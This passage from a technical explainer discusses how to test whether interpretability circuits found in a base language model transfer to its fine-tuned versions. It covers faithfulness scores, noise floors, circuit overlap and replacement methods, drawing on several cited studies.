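| The other model's circuit | 3.4 (0.85) | 6.0 (0.60) |

Inside the tuned model, the base circuit gives a logit difference of 6.0, which is more than the whole base model achieved, so the circuit's paths have become stronger. But the tuned model's own circuit reaches 9.0, so the tuned model also relies on paths that the base circuit lacks, which fine-tuning apparently added. The faithfulness of 0.60 does not by itself show that the old paths became stronger, so it helps to report the unnormalised values too.

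### The full design

A complete comparison tests both circuits in both models. A circuit is matched when it runs in the model where the researcher found it, and transferred when it runs in the other one. It is fairest to compare a transferred circuit with the matched circuit in the same model, because both are scored on the same prompts and relative to the same full-model performance. Comparing the base circuit's scores in the base and fine-tuned models is less informative, because the full-model performance used as the denominator also changes.

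If both matched circuits are faithful, the results have these likely meanings:

| Base circuit in the tuned model | Tuned circuit in the base model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| About as good as the matched circuit | About as good as the matched circuit | The same paths are enough in both models |
| Clearly worse | About as good | Tuning added paths and kept the old ones |
| About as good | Clearly worse | The tuned model needs only some of the old paths |
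| Clearly worse | Clearly worse | The models depend on at least partly different paths |

The middle two rows are less certain because two different mechanisms that share some edges can also transfer in only one direction.

Two more sets of circuits serve as controls, and all the circuits should have the same number of edges. Random circuits show how well a model performs with that many edges chosen at random. Rediscovered circuits come from the same model as the matched circuit but are found using new samples of prompts. If rediscovered tuned circuits score between 0.60 and 0.90 in the tuned model, a base circuit's score of 0.65 in that model is not evidence of rewiring. It would be evidence if the rediscovered circuits all scored between 0.85 and 0.90. The researcher should test every circuit on prompts not used to find any of them, since the matched circuit would otherwise have an unfair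 advantage.

The test prompts are another source of noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, which tests circuits across variants of a task in one model, estimates this noise by resampling the test prompts twice and comparing the same circuit's two faithfulness scores. The researchers repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as a noise floor. The floor was typically about 6 percentage points but reached 22 in one case. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the floor. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't account for noise from circuit discovery, because the circuit stays the same throughout.

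The faithfulness score becomes unreliable when a model behaves almost the same on clean and corrupted prompts, because the denominator is then close to zero and small changes in the circuit's output cause large swings in the score. The researchers excluded their variant about coloured boxes, where the noise floor was about 122 points. Comparisons of base and tuned models are prone to this problem when the base model can't do the task. The tuned circuit's score in the base model may then be meaningless, although the test in the other direction still works.

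### An entity-tracking circuit in three tuned models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, an open model released by Meta in 2023, answered 66% of these prompts correctly.

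"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained on users' conversations with a chatbot, and Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic with LoRA. FLoat-7B, which was trained for the study, used the same arithmetic data as Goat-7B but with full fine-tuning. Surprisingly, arithmetic training also improved entity tracking.

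Prakash and colleagues found the circuit in Llama-7B using path patching, which measures the effect of changing the signal along one path between two nodes. They started with the heads that directly affected the answer and worked backwards, collecting 90 heads in four groups. They then removed the heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. In each tuned model, they kept these 72 heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

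| Model | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits with the same number of heads had an average accuracy of 0.01 or less in every model. This is strong evidence that the tuned models still used the heads that mattered in Llama.

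This result is weaker evidence that the 72 heads explain the improvement. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the 72 heads alone were only 7 points more accurate than the original Llama model in Goat, and 6 points in FLoat. They therefore reproduce less than half of the gain. The faithfulness scores of 0.88 and 0.89 are high mainly because the original model already had most of the tuned models' accuracy. When a model improves on a task it could already do, the share of the improvement that the old circuit captures is worth reporting alongside faithfulness.

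When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found circuits of 175 heads in each, including nearly all of Llama's 72. Even if the larger circuits contained all 72, the Jaccard index would be only 72/175, or 0.41. A researcher measuring overlap might report this as a substantial change, although Llama's 72 heads alone gave almost nine tenths of the tuned models' accuracy.

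They also checked whether the heads had the same function in each model. In one test, they took the outputs of selected heads from a prompt whose answer was the third object in the list and inserted them into a run on another prompt whose answer was the first. If the heads carry the position of the answer, the model should name the third object in the second prompt. The heads that carried positions in Llama also did so in the tuned models. Another group of heads used the position to retrieve the object, and this group performed that function better after tuning.

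Finally, Prakash and colleagues ran Goat or FLoat on a prompt and inserted the outputs of particular heads into Llama as it ran on the same prompt. The outputs of the object-fetching heads alone raised Llama's accuracy to the tuned model's. This shows that the two models represent the object in compatible ways, but not that training improved those heads in particular. These heads affect the answer almost directly, so their outputs also include any improvement in the earlier parts of the tuned model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the gain comes both from the additional heads and from better encoding in the shared ones.

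This test was more lenient than an edge test because it kept every MLP block, with its tuned weights, and every connection between the retained heads. Fine-tuning could have completely rewired those connections without lowering the score.

### Anchoring circuits before and after instruction tuning

Owusu and colleagues ran the edge version of the test on their anchoring circuits in both directions. The base and tuned circuits shared about 65% of their edges. The table shows their faithfulness when 5% of the edges are kept, for prompts with misleadingly low and high numbers.

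| Model tested | Low numbers, own circuit | Low numbers, other model's circuit | High numbers, own circuit | High numbers, other model's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 0.917 | 0.291 | 0.998 | 1.103 |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.890 | 1.863 | 1.066 | 0.875 |
| Llama, base | 0.678 | 0.405 | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tuned | 0.408 | 0.166 | 0.864 | 0.571 |

On high numbers, most of the transferred circuits worked well, with a large drop only in the tuned Llama model. On low numbers, none worked well; for example, the base Qwen model's score fell from 0.917 with its own circuit to 0.291 with the tuned model's circuit. Random circuits scored about zero everywhere, so the transferred circuits' higher scores show that some of the relevant paths survived instruction tuning.

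The tuned Qwen model scored 1.863 on low numbers, which means the circuit's effect was almost twice as large as the full model's. The circuit probably lacked edges that normally work against the effect. If faithfulness means reproducing the model's behaviour, this transfer failed too, because its score is further from 1 than a score of 0.291 is. It would pass under the rule in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, which counts only shortfalls as failures.

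The drop in the tuned Llama model, from 0.408 to 0.166, is hard to interpret because the model's own circuit recovered only 41% of the effect it was supposed to explain. A better circuit of the same size existed, since the tuned model's circuit for high numbers scored 0.807 on low numbers. The poor score therefore came from the ranking of edges for low numbers, and a transfer test between two such rankings provides little evidence about the mechanism.

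The base Qwen model shows a similar oddity. On low-number prompts, the tuned model's low-number circuit scored 0.291 there, while its high-number circuit scored 0.777. A likely explanation is that the low-number circuit missed a few edges that the base model needs. If instruction tuning had instead moved the whole behaviour to new paths, we would expect both circuits to do badly. Rediscovered circuits would show how often such edges are missed by chance, but Owusu and colleagues did not include any.

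Transfer looked much more reliable on the summary score, which averages faithfulness over all circuit sizes. Matched circuits scored between 0.915 and 0.971, and circuits from the other version of the model scored between 0.903 and 0.985. In the base Qwen model on low numbers, where faithfulness had dropped sharply at 5%, the summary score dropped only from 0.971 to 0.910.

The average hides the drop because it mostly reflects very large circuits. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range. Random circuits averaged about 0.25, the score a circuit would get if it recovered nothing until it had half of the edges, then rose steadily to full recovery with all of them. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether small circuits transfer, and those are the ones researchers hope to understand.

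### Overlap does not predict transfer well

Hanna and colleagues compared overlap with transfer directly, using circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. For each pair of tasks, they measured the overlap between the circuits and ran each circuit on the other task. They divided the transferred circuit's faithfulness by that of the task's own circuit, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well.

Across all pairs, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. Much of this correlation comes from circuits with almost nothing in common, which rarely transfer, and nearly identical ones, which almost always do. Between these extremes, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (a diamond is a gem) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit's faithfulness on the capital task was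 0.61, but the capital circuit's faithfulness on the category task was only 0.2. Two variants of the Greater-Than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and their circuits transferred well in both directions.

The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted the difference in the first pair. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it. Which edges two circuits share also matters. For example, a circuit may fail completely if it lacks only the edge from the input embedding to the first MLP block. Most comparisons of base and tuned models find moderate overlap, the range in which Hanna and colleagues found overlap least informative.

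#### Different edges, similar performance

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives examples of circuits that overlap little but transfer well. In its copying task, the prompt gives five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then repeats the first five. The model should continue with the target. The researchers made separate sets of prompts from rarer and more common words. They then found circuits for each set in five Pythia models using ACDC, which removes edges whose corruption barely changes the output.

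In Pythia-410m, circuits for different word frequencies had an average Jaccard index of only 0.43. Yet the circuits for rarer words were 96.5% accurate on common words, and those for common words were 91.7% accurate on rarer words. The gap was wider in Pythia-1.4b, at 92.1% and 71.7%. The circuits for rarer words were generally larger in these models, which may explain why they transferred better.

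Most of the edges that appeared for only one word frequency were discovery noise, since only 1–2% of them came up again in all the repeated searches. When the researchers added these edges to the ones that every condition shared, accuracy on the other frequencies rose by 81–97% as much as on the frequency where they had found the edges, so the edges were useful but not specific to one frequency.

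The same experiment would work well for fine-tuning. A researcher could take the edges that the base and tuned circuits share, add those found only in the tuned circuit, and measure the improvement in both models. If the added edges help the tuned model much more than the base model, that is good evidence of rewiring. If they help both about equally, the base circuit probably lacks them because of the cut-off or noise in the discovery method.

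#### Similar edges, failed transfer

The opposite also happens. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* includes an eight-box task much like the one Prakash and colleagues used. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers found one circuit for prompts that asked about the third box in the list and another for prompts that asked about the eighth. The circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.46. On questions about the eighth box, that box's own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, but the third box's circuit reached only 39%. On questions about the third box, faithfulness fell from 108% with its own circuit to 96% with the eighth box's circuit, a smaller drop but still larger than the noise floor.

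One would not have expected such a failure from an overlap of 0.46. Circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts had an overlap of 0.58, and random circuits of this size would have an overlap of 0.026. Owusu and colleagues, who also kept 5% of the edges, found an overlap of 0.47 to 0.49 between their base and tuned circuits, nearly the same as the 0.46 here.

Within Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a pair of circuits with less overlap was more interchangeable than a pair with more. Circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had a Jaccard index of only 0.36, but on each kind of sum their scores matched to two decimal places. Circuits for the first and eighth boxes had a higher index, 0.45, but swapping them lowered the eighth box's score from 91% to 52% and the first box's from 97% to 79%.

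Of 136 pairs of task variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for the pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for those that transferred in only one, so overlap did not separate these two groups. The median was lower, at 0.45, for the pairs that transferred in neither direction.

All three studies vary the task or the prompts in an unchanged model instead of comparing checkpoints. Overlap and transfer might be more closely related after fine-tuning, but the reasons for the mismatch, such as unequal circuit sizes, interchangeable edges and a few indispensable edges, apply just as much to a pair of checkpoints.

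### Circuit size and the choice of replacement

Large circuits transfer easily. At the extreme, a list of all the edges transfers perfectly between any two models with the same architecture. Within each of four models, Owusu and colleagues ran the low-number circuit on high-number prompts and the reverse, and averaged the two scores. The average rose from 0.03–0.37 with 1% of the edges to 0.81–1.00 with 10%. The Jaccard index rose only slightly over the same range, from 0.46–0.53 to 0.52–0.60. Some of the rise in the average score must occur because larger circuits usually work better in their own model too, so it is best to plot matched and transferred circuits together over a range of sizes. The most informative sizes are those at which the matched circuit already works well and random circuits still score close to zero.

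Keeping whole nodes makes a circuit larger than its list of edges suggests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways to run the same circuit. One keeps only the selected edges, and the other keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid differences between circuits. Two transfer scores are therefore comparable only if both tests kept just the selected edges or both kept whole nodes.

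The result also depends on which values replace the outputs of nodes outside the circuit. Activations from a corrupted prompt still contain everything it shares with the original prompt, such as the numbers in Wang and colleagues' arithmetic problems. Average activations remove more of this information, and zeros remove even the constant part of each node's output, which later layers may depend on. Hanna and colleagues warn that zeros can break a model even when the removed nodes are unimportant, but they expect averages to give results similar to corrupted prompts.

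*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 paper by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, for the finding that faithfulness scores can change with the replacement method, and that a good average score can hide failures on individual prompts. Its own results also varied with the method. With activations from corrupted prompts, the edges found for one word frequency helped that frequency slightly more than the others, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. With average activations, the difference was not significant in any of them. With zeros, it nearly disappeared, but the larger models' accuracy also fell almost to chance, which left little room for a difference to appear.

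The replacement method could make one model's circuit look worse for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. If tuning has made a model more dependent on the constant part of its activations, replacing activations with zeros will do more damage to it than to the base model. Repeating the test with corrupted activations and with average activations, each calculated in the model under test, would help to reveal this.

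### Enough to produce the behaviour, but not necessarily in the same way

A successful transfer shows that the base model's paths are enough to produce the tuned model's behaviour, but those paths may not do the same work as before. The tuned weights determine what each head computes, and the list of edges doesn't constrain it. For example, Chhabra and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to repeat the wrong name, and its main name mover reversed its role. The original circuit might well still pass a transfer test in that model. Testing what individual heads carry, as Prakash and colleagues did, would reveal the reversal.

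A circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* mixed equal numbers of addition problems and questions about boxes, and found a single circuit for the mixture in the Llama model. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found separately for each task failed on the other task: the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of these separate circuits. A base model's circuit could likewise combine two ways of doing one task. If fine-tuning made the model stop using one and rely on the other, the combined circuit would still transfer, and the test would not detect the change. Running the test separately for different types of prompt makes this less likely.

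Success also does not show that the tuned model needs the base model's circuit, since it may have acquired another route that works equally well. To check, a researcher can reverse the test by corrupting the circuit's edges and leaving all the others clean. If the tuned model still behaves normally, it can produce the behaviour without the base model's circuit. If the same intervention stops the base model from producing the behaviour, the alternative route probably came from fine-tuning.
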